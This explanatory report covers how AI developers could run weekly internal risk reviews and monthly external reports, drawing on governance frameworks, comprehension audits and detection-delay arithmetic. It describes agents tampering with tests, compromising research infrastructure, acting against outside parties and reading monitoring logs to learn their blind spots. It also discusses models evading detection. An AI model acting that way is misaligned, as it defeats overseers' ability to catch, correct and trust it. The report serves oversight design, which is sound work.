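# Weekly internal risk reviews and monthly external reports in AI research

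## What are weekly risk reviews and monthly external reports?

A weekly risk review is a scheduled meeting or procedure in which people inside a company examine the current risks of a research programme, with the power to change or stop the work. A monthly external report describes those risks and the safeguards against them. The company sends it to an outside body, such as a regulator or an independent research group, every month whether or not anything has gone wrong. In artificial intelligence, the research programme is the design, training and testing of AI models, and much of the risk arises inside the company, well before any customer uses a product.

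No known published rule or company policy pairs a weekly internal review with a monthly external report. The pair is a specific schedule to compare with those in use. California has a looser reporting requirement in SB 53, a 2025 law that applies to developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) quotes the clause that requires those developers to report on the risks of using their own models "every three months or pursuant to another reasonable schedule". A developer could presumably choose to report monthly, but the law doesn't require it.

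An invented case shows how the two practices fit together. An engineer asks an AI agent (a model that can run programs and complete long tasks by itself) to speed up some training code. On Tuesday the agent edits the tests that score its work so that faulty code passes. Monitoring software logs the edit, but nobody reads the log until the weekly review the following Monday. The detection delay, the time between an event and a reviewer noticing it, is six days. The reviewers remove the agent's permission to edit tests and order a rerun of the affected experiments. They also report the edit to the head of research, as a standing rule requires for any tampering with tests. This step is called escalation, which means passing a concern to someone with the authority to act on it, under a rule fixed beforehand. The head of research lets similar agents continue under closer monitoring.

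At the end of the month, the company reports to the outside body what the agent did, how long the edit went unnoticed, what the reviewers changed and who approved the rest. The company also states the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. Here that would include the chance that other agents have altered tests in ways the software does not log. A month later, the company has to report whether the fix worked.

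Nobody was harmed in this case, so a rule about serious accidents would probably never have brought it to an outsider's attention. In their guide for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Delaney and colleagues call for a low threshold for including this kind of misbehaviour in risk reports, so that warning signs are reported before anyone has confirmed a serious problem.

### Reports that follow the calendar, a change or an accident

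The monthly report is a periodic report, meaning the calendar sets its due date. The review interval is the time between two scheduled reviews or reports, which is one week for the internal reviews and one month for the external reports.

An incident report covers one harmful or dangerous event and is due within a set time after the event or its discovery (15 days under SB 53, or 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury). An event-triggered report is due when something specified changes, most obviously when there is a more capable model, even if nothing has gone wrong. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put risk assessment first among five principles for AI legislation. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wants frontier developers to assess alignment (whether a model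 behaves as people intend), monitoring and security whenever they start training a new frontier model, start using one internally, or launch one.

Delaney and colleagues combine scheduled and triggered reporting in one procedure. The developer first assesses whether an internal system poses a higher risk than anything it has released to the public. The system could be more capable, have fewer safety features, or have been trained in a way that makes bad intentions harder to rule out. If the risk is higher, the developer checks whether its existing safety case still holds. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If the safety case no longer covers the risk, the developer must send the regulator an updated one within 14 days. A significant and unforeseen incident should also prompt a new safety case, so one incident can require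 two documents. If the existing safety case still holds, the developer reports anyway once three months have passed.

Monthly reports are useful even if every important change is already supposed to trigger a report. Delaney and colleagues point out that internal models often change through short-lived variants and experimental alterations. Each change, such as a new tool or a round of extra training, may look too small to count, but together they can produce a system notably riskier than the one somebody assessed. A fixed date also avoids relying on someone in the company to judge that a triggering event has occurred, when that person may have a deadline that a new safety case would make them miss.

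Reporting on a fixed schedule has drawbacks. When little has changed, Delaney and colleagues would let a developer largely reaffirm its previous report, which saves effort but also makes it easy to do so without thinking. A company that waited for the monthly report to mention a dangerous event on the second of the month would be telling outsiders four weeks late. Periodic reports can therefore supplement incident reports but are a poor replacement for them.

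### Why the checks cannot wait for a release

A safety check at launch suits an ordinary product but comes late for an AI model, because the developer has usually been running the model for some time. A developer's use of its own AI models inside the company, including models it never releases, is called internal use.

Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest recent case. According to Delaney and colleagues, an early version was available inside Anthropic from 24 February 2026, exactly six weeks before Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. Anthropic ran a 24-hour review before internal deployment began, but a day's testing can only cover what the testers think to try, and staff then had six weeks to find new uses for the model. Six weekly reviews would have fallen in that period, while a review tied to the public announcement would have come at the end of it.

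The gap between first internal use and launch varies a good deal. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch. Outside testers had access to GPT-5 for three weeks before launch, but OpenAI may have used it for longer. Some models have no launch in the usual sense. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small set of cybersecurity partners and did not plan to sell it generally, because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, as Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Such a pause may well be prudent, but it means that a check scheduled for launch day has no date.

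Internal models also have access that public ones lack. Delaney and colleagues list training infrastructure, safety tests, security controls and the model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Staff sometimes work with versions that have no safety filters. Delaney and colleagues worry about sabotage of the company's own research, misuse by an insider, and theft or escape of the weights, all of which can happen without any paying customers. A similar incident has already happened at OpenAI, which shut down a training service on 20 July 2026 after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

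Developers have started to add some checks on internal use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers unreleased models and has a section on review before internal deployment. Anthropic has also said it will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. These checks happen either around the start of a model's internal use or months apart, and a weekly review is meant to cover the time in between.

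### How much of the research AI systems do

More work now gets done in that stretch because of automated AI research, in which AI systems help design, train and test other AI systems.

The newest independent measurement is the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The Indian Express reported the main figures from the 11-week study in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Scores on standard tests of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Human researchers remained in control and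 mostly used the models as assistants.

Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model told METR that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. This estimate comes from informal polls and interviews, and it is much larger than the doubling in the pace of model progress. Some of the difference is probably optimism. Some of it may be real, since people can get through their own tasks much faster without the whole programme speeding up as much.

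Readers cannot check much of this for themselves. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR disclosed that the company removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details could show other developers how to go faster.

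A rate of progress is in any case different from a share of the research. For shares, the available figures come from the companies:

- Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, a figure from September 2026 in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*. Anthropic means by this that Claude can complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision.
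- Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase as of May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company warns that counting lines of code measures quantity over quality.
- OpenAI's research organisation logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, in figures that Help Net Security reported in September. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention, and agents rarely did high-level planning.

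Averaging these figures would be a mistake, as would reading the 80% as the share of research that machines do, because writing code is only one part of research. Another part is choosing which experiments deserve computing power, where Anthropic still sees a large gap between Claude and its staff. OpenAI published further evidence in November, which *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) called similar to METR's "though less alarming". The companies also don't publish on a common basis. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found no systematic reporting on the share of research that AI does, or on how far improvements in the models come from AI's ideas.

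At the OpenAI ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays to eight human hours, one researcher's 40-hour week comes with roughly 15.5 agent-workdays. A weekly review therefore covers much more than a week's work per person, most of it done by agents.

### What the schedule is for

The schedule has three purposes: to notice problems early, to force a decision about them, and to let outsiders hold the company to account.

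The weekly review, more than the monthly report, is meant to catch problems early. Someone looks at the logs and test results every week, even when no alarm has gone off, so they may notice a slow change that no single event would reveal. Delaney and colleagues think regular, detailed reporting may be one of the few mechanisms available for catching the risks of internal use before they cause harm.

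A fixed meeting date also makes it harder to leave a concern unresolved in a chat thread. The people at the meeting have to decide whether to continue, change or stop the work, and if they continue, specific people are responsible for that decision. The monthly report adds a different pressure, because somebody has to write down the residual risk and argue that it is acceptable. Delaney and colleagues recommend that the writer include the strongest counterarguments to the company's own conclusion.

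Reports make a company accountable only if some reader is able to dispute them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could dispute this because Anthropic had made its claim in writing, and because METR had seen a private version of the report and other unpublished data. An outside body that saw only the monthly report would have to rely on what the company chose to include. This has led to interest in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to some of its staff, models and records (OpenAI calls them embedded assessors). Anthropic has begun working with some, and an evaluator in that position could compare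 the monthly report with the minutes of the weekly reviews.

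## Who reviews risk inside an AI company, what do they look at, and what can they stop?

An embedded evaluator can compare a report with the minutes only if the company holds review meetings. The large developers have review bodies, but these meet mostly when a model is about to move to a new stage, and no developer appears to have published a commitment to weekly meetings. Some also have less power than their names suggest. At OpenAI, the teams that respond to alarms have clearer instructions to stop work than the senior group that reviews catastrophic risk has.

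### OpenAI's advisory group and its 30-minute rule

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on catastrophic risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group examines models before deployment. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the group's chair and members, and can reappoint members after their one-year terms.

The external launch of a frontier model triggers a review, as do an agent that substantially extends what AI systems can do (even if only staff will use it), a significant change in how people can use an existing model, and an update that turns out to be much more capable than expected. Staff run automated tests and send the results to the group in a Capabilities Report. Each test has a score, fixed in advance, at which the model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. The group can conclude that the model has crossed the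 threshold, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for deeper research such as laboratory studies. For a model over the threshold, a Safeguards Report also sets out the ways severe harm could happen, how well the safeguards work against each, and the risk that remains.

The group can then recommend deployment, more evidence or stronger safeguards, but leadership decides. Leadership can accept a residual risk against the group's advice, and can also decide without the group's participation. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster". Only the board is above leadership. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

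OpenAI has not published how often the advisory group meets. There is a fast track for urgent risks, and OpenAI reviews the framework itself at least once a year. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European legal requirements, adds one scheduled check, in which the company decides every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models. It can skip the update if a model's capabilities have not materially changed, or if a more capable model is due within a month.

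According to the same document, when OpenAI accepts a risk, it writes down why the risk is acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. Those conditions would make a good checklist for a weekly reviewer, who could check whether any had come true.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a newer arrangement in which a model moves from research to internal deployment and then to external deployment. During research, OpenAI confines the model to isolated environments. During internal deployment, staff test its alignment and watch its behaviour closely. The model needs a safety review to move to each new stage. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these determinations, and the board's committee oversees them. A model is therefore reviewed before internal deployment, but these reviews don't cover the weeks it spends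 within a stage.

It is unclear how much of OpenAI's older review process still works as written. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the Preparedness Framework was under revision. (The breach was an attack by OpenAI's own agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.) The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI maintains that the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Whether the team still exists matters because the advisory group needs someone to run the tests whose results it reviews.

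The people who can stop work fastest at OpenAI are much lower in the company. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a monitoring system that examines a model's internal activity at every token, the small chunk of text a model produces at each step. Automated investigators then look into anything suspicious, including the agent's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the concern looks like a violation of a critical security boundary, the alert goes to safety, security and research teams, who have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

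If both targets hold, the work should stop within about an hour. The rule applies to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and to evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as one called Sol. In August, OpenAI extended it to all tool use by Astra, a more capable model. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

This rule is strong because the default under uncertainty is to pause, and the people who want to continue have to show that the alert was wrong. At the top of the company, by contrast, leadership can go ahead while the advisory group is still unsure. OpenAI may be moving its training decisions towards the stricter default. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (OpenAI, September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier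 reinforcement learning run, and described full safety cases as something to build towards.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

Anthropic gave more of the authority to one staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy as it stood in 2025, this officer and the chief executive jointly decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough for deployment. They had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, what they had decided, but neither body had to approve the deployment first. The Trust could influence these decisions indirectly by helping to elect the directors, who could replace the chief executive.

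Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 relied on internal councils, including an AGI Safety Council, to approve a response plan when a model reached an alert threshold. Under Meta's framework from the same month, a leadership team decided whether to approve a release, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. Neither company committed to meeting at fixed intervals. Both frameworks gave the final decision to people who are also responsible for the company's products.

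The developers once published triggers for retesting models that were easy to compare. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) lists how much "effective compute" (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) had to grow before each developer tested a model again. The threshold was a twofold increase for OpenAI, fourfold for Anthropic and sixfold for Google DeepMind. OpenAI's threshold seems to come from an older version of its framework, since it is missing from the later list of triggers. A trigger based on effective compute leads to a new test after a large training run, but not when a model has only received new tools.

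### Separating the people who take risks from the people who check them

Banks and many other large organisations divide this work into three lines of defence. The teams whose work creates a risk manage it day to day. A separate risk or compliance function sets limits and challenges those teams. Internal auditors check whether both groups do what they claim, and report to the board. In an AI company, the researchers who run agents are responsible for the risk, and safety and security staff, along with a body like OpenAI's advisory group, oversee them. The auditors would check whether alerts went to the right people and whether a pause recorded in the minutes actually happened.

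AI companies seem to lack auditors. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found that developers mostly pay outsiders to test particular model capabilities or to certify their information security. The researchers saw little evidence that anybody checks company-wide governance or compliance with the companies' own safety frameworks. External checks largely did not cover the internal use of models before release.

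Gomez and colleagues describe three things an auditor could examine:

- The model itself, for example whether tests of dangerous capabilities reflect its real behaviour. This gives the most direct evidence, but the findings go out of date fastest and the work is the most likely to hold up a release.
- The systems around the model, such as access controls, logging and incident response. These change more slowly, and auditors with ordinary security experience can do much of the work.
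- Governance, meaning who can decide what and how concerns travel upwards. Gomez and colleagues rate this as the cheapest to audit and the slowest to go out of date.

The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but they suggest a sensible starting point for a company with a weekly review. An auditor could pick twenty decisions from a quarter's meeting minutes and check how many the company carried out. This requires no expertise in machine learning, and if the figure were low, the board would know that the meetings were mostly for show.

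The audit team is independent because it reports directly to the board, not through the managers whose work it audits. The chief audit executive proposes the audit plan and the board approves it. Gomez and colleagues favour a team with an internal chief and some outside specialists. Outsiders find it easier to criticise the company, but each extra person with access to logs, code and unreleased models adds a security risk. Companies can limit that risk by giving auditors different levels of access, keeping sensitive material in a closed environment, or restricting how long access lasts.

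In a paper that draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, Hastings-Woodhouse imagines the US government taking over the development of AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every cognitive task. She proposes an internal audit team to scrutinise how the project manages risk, and a separate team to estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each development checkpoint. Nobody on the second team could be responsible for managing the risks, because someone who built a safeguard is poorly placed to estimate how likely it is to fail.

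In her design, warnings about dangerous capabilities would go to the project's leaders, the auditors and the risk-monitoring team, so a leader who wanted to suppress a warning would know that two other teams had it. Either technical staff or leadership could start an emergency pause. Staff who disagreed with a safety decision could use a formal process to resolve the dispute, and a representative would speak for them so that they could stay anonymous. Congress would give the board binding authority over decisions such as whether to train a new model.

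Nobody has tried the whole design, and a private company can't give its board powers that come from Congress. But most other parts of the design need no new law. For example, a company could send each weekly review to an auditor and a board member when it sends it to the chief executive, which would only require adding two recipients to an email.

### What happens in a weekly review

The documented practices cover most of what a weekly procedure needs, starting with the evidence to review. Delaney and colleagues, in their guide to reporting on internal use, sort the risk factors into means, motive and opportunity. Means are the model's capabilities. Motive covers signs that it might act against its developers' intentions, and opportunity is what its access and the gaps in monitoring would let it do.

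OpenAI's testing and monitoring rules and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) both offer indicators under each heading. The paper discusses ways to measure whether human oversight is keeping up. The limits in the right-hand column are illustrative.

| | What reviewers could collect each week | A limit they could set beforehand |
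|---|---|---|
| Means | Scores on automated capability tests; the longest tasks that agents finish without help | A score that obliges staff to run deeper tests |
| Motive | Attempts to get round safeguards; faked test results; deception in alignment tests | One confirmed case |
| Opportunity | New tools, passwords and internet access; tool use that nobody monitors; alerts still open; time taken to find serious defects; AI-written changes that no person commented on | Any unmonitored tool use by the most capable model |

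Reviewers need to read the rows together. A model with worrying behaviour and no access can do little harm, but the same model becomes more dangerous once somebody gives it a password. The motive row is the hardest to interpret, because a week without alerts could mean that the model behaved well or that the monitor missed something. OpenAI describes a level of capability at which a model can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods, and an empty row should reassure reviewers less as a model approaches that level.

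Reviewers then compare the figures with limits that the company set before anyone saw the results. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a wide gap between the level of capability that staff must report and the level that stops the work. A weekly review would therefore need two limits for each indicator, one that requires an explanation and a higher one that requires a pause. Reviewers also need a rule for unclear results. OpenAI has treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that they had, and a weekly review could adopt the same rule.

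Automated research lacks the limits it needs. Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a value at which its published figures on automation would trigger any restriction. Without one, the figures are interesting to outsiders, but weekly reviewers can't use them to decide when to act.

The reviewers then decide whether the work continues, continues under new conditions or stops. One named person has to carry out the decision by a set date, preferably before the next meeting. The company should also settle in advance what happens if that person misses the deadline. The obvious choice is to pause the affected work until the decision is carried out.

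The written record should contain the figures, the limits in force that day, the decision, the reasons and any disagreement. OpenAI already promises to document the reports its advisory group receives, along with the group's decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. Recording the limits each week means that anyone who later loosens one leaves evidence of the change.

Some findings have to go to senior management, and the rule should specify whom to tell, how quickly, and whom to tell instead if that person is part of the problem. Hastings-Woodhouse uses the CRITIC system as a model, which US agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The system delivered messages to every recipient at once and gave them priority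 over less urgent traffic. An AI company has far fewer people to reach, and its delays are more likely to come from an engineer wondering whether a strange log entry is worth raising with the chief executive, which is a good reason to write the rule down.

### Testing whether anyone understands the work

A review can follow its process correctly and still approve research that none of the reviewers understand. Anthropic's definition of research that Claude "leads" still has a person supervising, correcting and approving the output. Bodkin and colleagues observe that none of this requires the person to understand the output. They quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

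Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which an independent auditor questions the people responsible for a piece of research to find out whether they understand it. Each audit covers a "contribution", such as a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to the training method. A contribution may consist of hundreds of code changes by hundreds of agents. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is responsible for all of it, even if they wrote little or none of it.

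The auditors, who need a subject expert's technical knowledge, choose a contribution and study its code, results and history without telling the team. They then call a meeting with too little notice for anyone to learn the work from scratch. The meeting resembles an oral thesis defence and might last up to 90 minutes. The team has to explain how the contribution works, why they designed it that way and how it fails. They can use AI tools to find and display things but not to answer questions. Team members can divide up the knowledge, but at least one of them has to be able to answer on each important point.

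Contributors need a thorough understanding of the design, the software's behaviour and the process they followed, and they need to know the results well. They need not explain why a trained model behaves as it does beyond what the field in general understands, which is sensible because nobody could pass otherwise. A pass therefore shows that contributors understand how they built the model, but not necessarily why it behaves as it does.

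The grade is a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline for improvement, or a failure. One critical gap is enough to fail. After a failure, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the contribution, including releases for internal use, until the team has fixed the problem and the auditors have verified the fix. The pause stays in place during an appeal. After repeated failures, the whole unit loses its authority to release anything, and the company may have to withdraw earlier releases. The audit should have no effect on anyone's performance review, since people who fear for their jobs have a strong reason to bluff.

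Auditors can examine only a sample of contributions, so they have to decide how large it should be. If a fraction *f* of contributions would fail, and the auditors choose *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. With a quarter of contributions failing, 17 audits give a 99% chance. Bodkin and colleagues consider 17 audits a modest budget for three months. At 90 minutes each, they come to about 25 hours of meetings, plus a good deal more preparation. If only 5% of contributions would fail, the same 17 audits find a failure just 58% of the time, and reaching 99% takes 90 audits. Random audits are good at detecting that a company has broadly lost track of its own research, but they could easily miss a single important team that has. To find such a team, auditors would have to target contributions with warning signs, such as large changes that drew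 almost no human comment.

Nobody has yet reported trying comprehension audits at a frontier developer, so the case for them relies on indirect evidence. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which software developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood it less well, without a significant average gain in efficiency. They also cite older work by Mosier and colleagues, which found that people check automated systems more carefully when they feel accountable for the decision. If that holds here, the possibility of an audit could help even in weeks without one.

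### One invented week

This example uses a fictional company of 100 researchers, with made-up figures and limits. At the ratio OpenAI reported for its research organisation, the researchers' agents do about 1,550 workdays of labour a week. The company's head of risk chairs the review and reports to a committee of the board. The head of research attends and argues but has no vote.

Between Monday and Friday the monitoring software raises 240 concerns. Automated investigators close 228 of them and pass 12 to people, who pause two pieces of work and dismiss the other ten concerns as false alarms. On Friday evening a risk analyst assembles the indicators and sends them to everyone who will attend the weekly review.

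Monday's meeting starts with what the company's best model can do. A new version scored 71 on a test of long software tasks. The company had set 70 as the score that requires an explanation and 80 as the score that requires a pause. The reviewers let the work continue but forbid any new permissions until staff have repeated the alignment tests. The head of evaluations has until Thursday to get those tests done.

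The reviewers find nothing confirmed under motive. Under opportunity, the analyst has noticed that three of the ten false alarms look alike. In each, an agent on a different team asked for permission to read the monitoring logs, and an engineer agreed because the agent was trying to work out why an experiment had crashed. Each request was reasonable, but together the approvals let agents across the company see what the monitoring software records, and therefore what it misses. A standing rule requires the security team to approve such access, and two of the engineers had skipped that step. The reviewers withdraw all three permissions that afternoon and give the head of security a week to search the previous six weeks for similar cases.

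The people who cleared the alerts had seen them one at a time, with 30 minutes for each.

The last item is a filter that chooses data for a training run due to start on Thursday. Agents wrote its 9,000 lines of code, and one researcher approved them in 11 minutes. The reviewers ask the company's auditors for a comprehension audit, which takes place on Wednesday. The two researchers responsible explain the filter's purpose and results well, but neither can explain why it throws out every document above a certain length. The auditors grade this as a failure, and the training run can't start.

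The head of research objects because the run has three days of expensive computing time reserved. Under the company's escalation rule, she can appeal to the chief executive, who can overrule the pause only in writing, with a copy to the board's committee the same day. The chief executive keeps the pause in place but lets her use the computing time for a smaller run with the old filter.

By the next Monday, the two researchers have found the cause. An agent had added the length limit to save memory, and the limit was removing most of the long transcripts in which other agents admitted to mistakes. A model trained on the remaining transcripts might have learned to admit fewer of its own mistakes. The alignment tests found no problems on Thursday, so the reviewers lift the ban on new permissions. The search of old logs is only half finished, so the reviewers keep agents from accessing the monitoring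 logs for another week.

### Where the procedure breaks

In the fictional company, the head of research could not dismiss the head of risk. Without that protection, the week would have gone differently. At OpenAI, the leadership that wants to launch a model also appoints the Safety Advisory Group, chooses its chair and decides every year whom to reappoint. Nothing in the public record shows that a member has lost their place for giving unwelcome advice. But members know who renews their terms, and if that led them to withhold objections, it would be hard for outsiders to tell.

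Leadership could reasonably have the final decision, because somebody has to weigh a risk against the drawbacks of delay, and a committee with that power could block a launch merely by failing to reach a view. To keep leadership from acting alone, a company could require the group's written advice by a fixed date, allow leadership to reject that advice in writing, and send both documents to the board. Leadership could then still overrule the group, but not without the board knowing. Bodkin and colleagues leave a similar gap in their scheme. Their auditors are independent, but engineering and research leaders enforce the pause, so the head of research in the example would be responsible for stopping her own training run while the auditors monitored whether she had.

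A company can also change its limits after seeing the results. In the version of its framework quoted above, OpenAI stated that it had no models at the Critical level, its highest capability category, and that it expected to update the framework before reaching that level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. Reports that it was rewriting the framework followed on 18 August. OpenAI was tightening its controls at the time, which considerably hindered its research, so it doesn't appear to have been loosening a rule to get a model through. Still, it is uncomfortable that the company was revising the rules while the model they were meant to govern was already running.

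The framework also lets OpenAI adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, but OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met this condition. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Companies should be able to change their risk limits, because some turn out to measure the wrong thing. In a survey of 25 AI researchers by Field, Douglas and Krueger, which Bodkin and colleagues cite, one researcher complained that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the risk that people fear. A weekly review can allow changes but apply each new limit only from the next meeting, so that the old limit still governs anything already under review. Publishing changes is too slow to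 replace this rule. OpenAI promises to publish material changes to its governance framework within 30 days, by which time a weekly review could have met four times under the new rules.

Volume is the hardest of these failures to fix. Bodkin and colleagues studied leading open-source AI projects and found that code output had risen while human reviewers made fewer comments per line. The rate was far lower for code from automated accounts. They also quote Anthropic's prediction that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't check code as quickly as Claude writes it. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, has said the company is at a stage where people manage agents "by exception", meaning they look when something flags a problem.

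The fictional company also worked this way, and its review depended on software having correctly closed 228 concerns before any person saw them. Suppose the reviewers reread 20 of those at random each week. They would have an almost 90% chance of finding a mistake if the software had wrongly closed one in ten, but a less than 20% chance if it had wrongly closed one in a hundred, and they might miss the only mistake that mattered. Using a second AI system to check the first would help only to the extent that the two make different mistakes, which is doubtful if they come from the same developer and had similar training.

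Once agents produce more work than reviewers can check, the company has to choose between accepting unchecked work and letting its agents do less. A weekly review could enforce the second option by setting a limit on unreviewed work and pausing new tasks when the backlog exceeds it, though this would be very unpopular with the people waiting for results.

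## How often does a risk review or report need to happen?

Problems take longer to discover when unchecked work piles up or reviewers meet less often. The delay also depends on how likely reviewers are to find a given problem at each meeting.

### How long a problem goes unnoticed

Suppose reviewers meet every *T* days and problems begin at random times in between. On average, a problem is then *T*/2 days old when the next meeting starts. If the reviewers notice any given problem with probability *p* at each meeting, they need 1/*p* meetings on average to find it. The first meeting comes after *T*/2 days and every later one takes another *T* days, so:

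average detection delay = *T*/2 + *T*(1/*p* − 1) = *T*(1/*p* − 1/2)

If a company meets weekly and has a 50% chance of noticing a problem at each meeting, it will notice the problem an average of 7 × (2 − 0.5) = 10.5 days after it begins. Waiting for the next monthly report to tell anyone outside adds about 15 days on average. Outsiders would therefore learn of a typical problem nearly four weeks after it began, not counting the time needed to write the report.

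| Average delay in days | Reviewers always notice | They notice half the time | They notice one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly review | 3.5 | 10.5 | 31.5 |
| Monthly review (30 days) | 15 | 45 | 135 |
| Quarterly review (91 days) | 46 | 137 | 410 |

Reviewing risks more often helps only if people still have time to read the evidence. Suppose a company takes a monthly review that catches 80% of problems and splits the same effort into four shallow weekly reviews that catch 20% each. The average delay before a problem is caught rises from 22.5 days to 31.5. Weekly reviewers need to catch about 38% of existing problems at each review to match the average delay of a monthly review that never misses anything.

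Some delays are also longer than the averages suggest. If each weekly review has a 50% chance of catching a problem, one problem in eight will get past three reviews and be at least two weeks old by the third.

The formula assumes that problems start at random times, which may be wrong. A team that gets its approval on Monday will probably start its riskiest run that afternoon, so nobody reviews the run for almost a week. The average wait for the next meeting would then be closer to *T* than to *T*/2.

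A more serious weakness is the assumption that all problems are equally easy to notice. Suppose instead that half of them leave clear traces in the logs and the other half leave none. Reviewers would still catch half of all new problems at the first meeting, but however often they met, they would never catch the rest unless the company improved its logs.

The formula also covers only the time until somebody notices. If an agent can do the damage in an hour, even a perfect weekly review can usually reveal it only afterwards.

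### How much a model can change between reviews

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put the doubling time of METR's "time horizon" at roughly four months. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need for it. At that rate, the horizon grows by about 4% in a week, 19% in a month and 68% in a quarter. If a model had a ten-hour horizon at one quarterly report, its successor would have a horizon of nearly 17 hours by the next. The horizon would almost triple in the six months between OpenAI's scheduled decisions on whether to update its reports.

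These figures measure the length of tasks, not risk, and METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The growth is also uneven. A research team may use the same model for six weeks and then switch to a much better one overnight, so growth is close to the 4% weekly average in hardly any week.

The doubling time is a better argument against quarterly reviews than for weekly ones. Delaney and colleagues point out that a safety case is most likely to go out of date where it relies on a model being incapable of causing harm. Such an argument made in January may be false by March. Arguments that rely on access controls can last longer, but only if staff regularly test the controls by attacking them. A company could therefore recheck its claims about capability every month, or whenever a new model arrives, and recheck longer-lasting claims less often.

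The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents open internet access during some cyber tests because it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models. In July 2026, some of those agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI acknowledged in its *Incident Report* that it had not revisited its judgement quickly enough as the models improved. A monthly review that covered this judgement would have given staff several chances to reconsider it.

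### The price of looking often

More frequent reviews produce more false alarms, in which a figure crosses its limit by chance when nothing is wrong. Suppose each review has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the reviews are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^*n*, where *n* is the number of reviews. This is about 19% for quarterly reviews, 46% for monthly reviews and 93% for weekly reviews.

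A weekly review that tracks one indicator with a 5% chance of a false alarm each week would have between two and three false alarms a year. Real reviews track more than one indicator. With ten independent indicators, each with the same 5% chance, four in ten meetings would have at least one false alarm. People who see enough false alarms will start to assume that the next alarm is false too.

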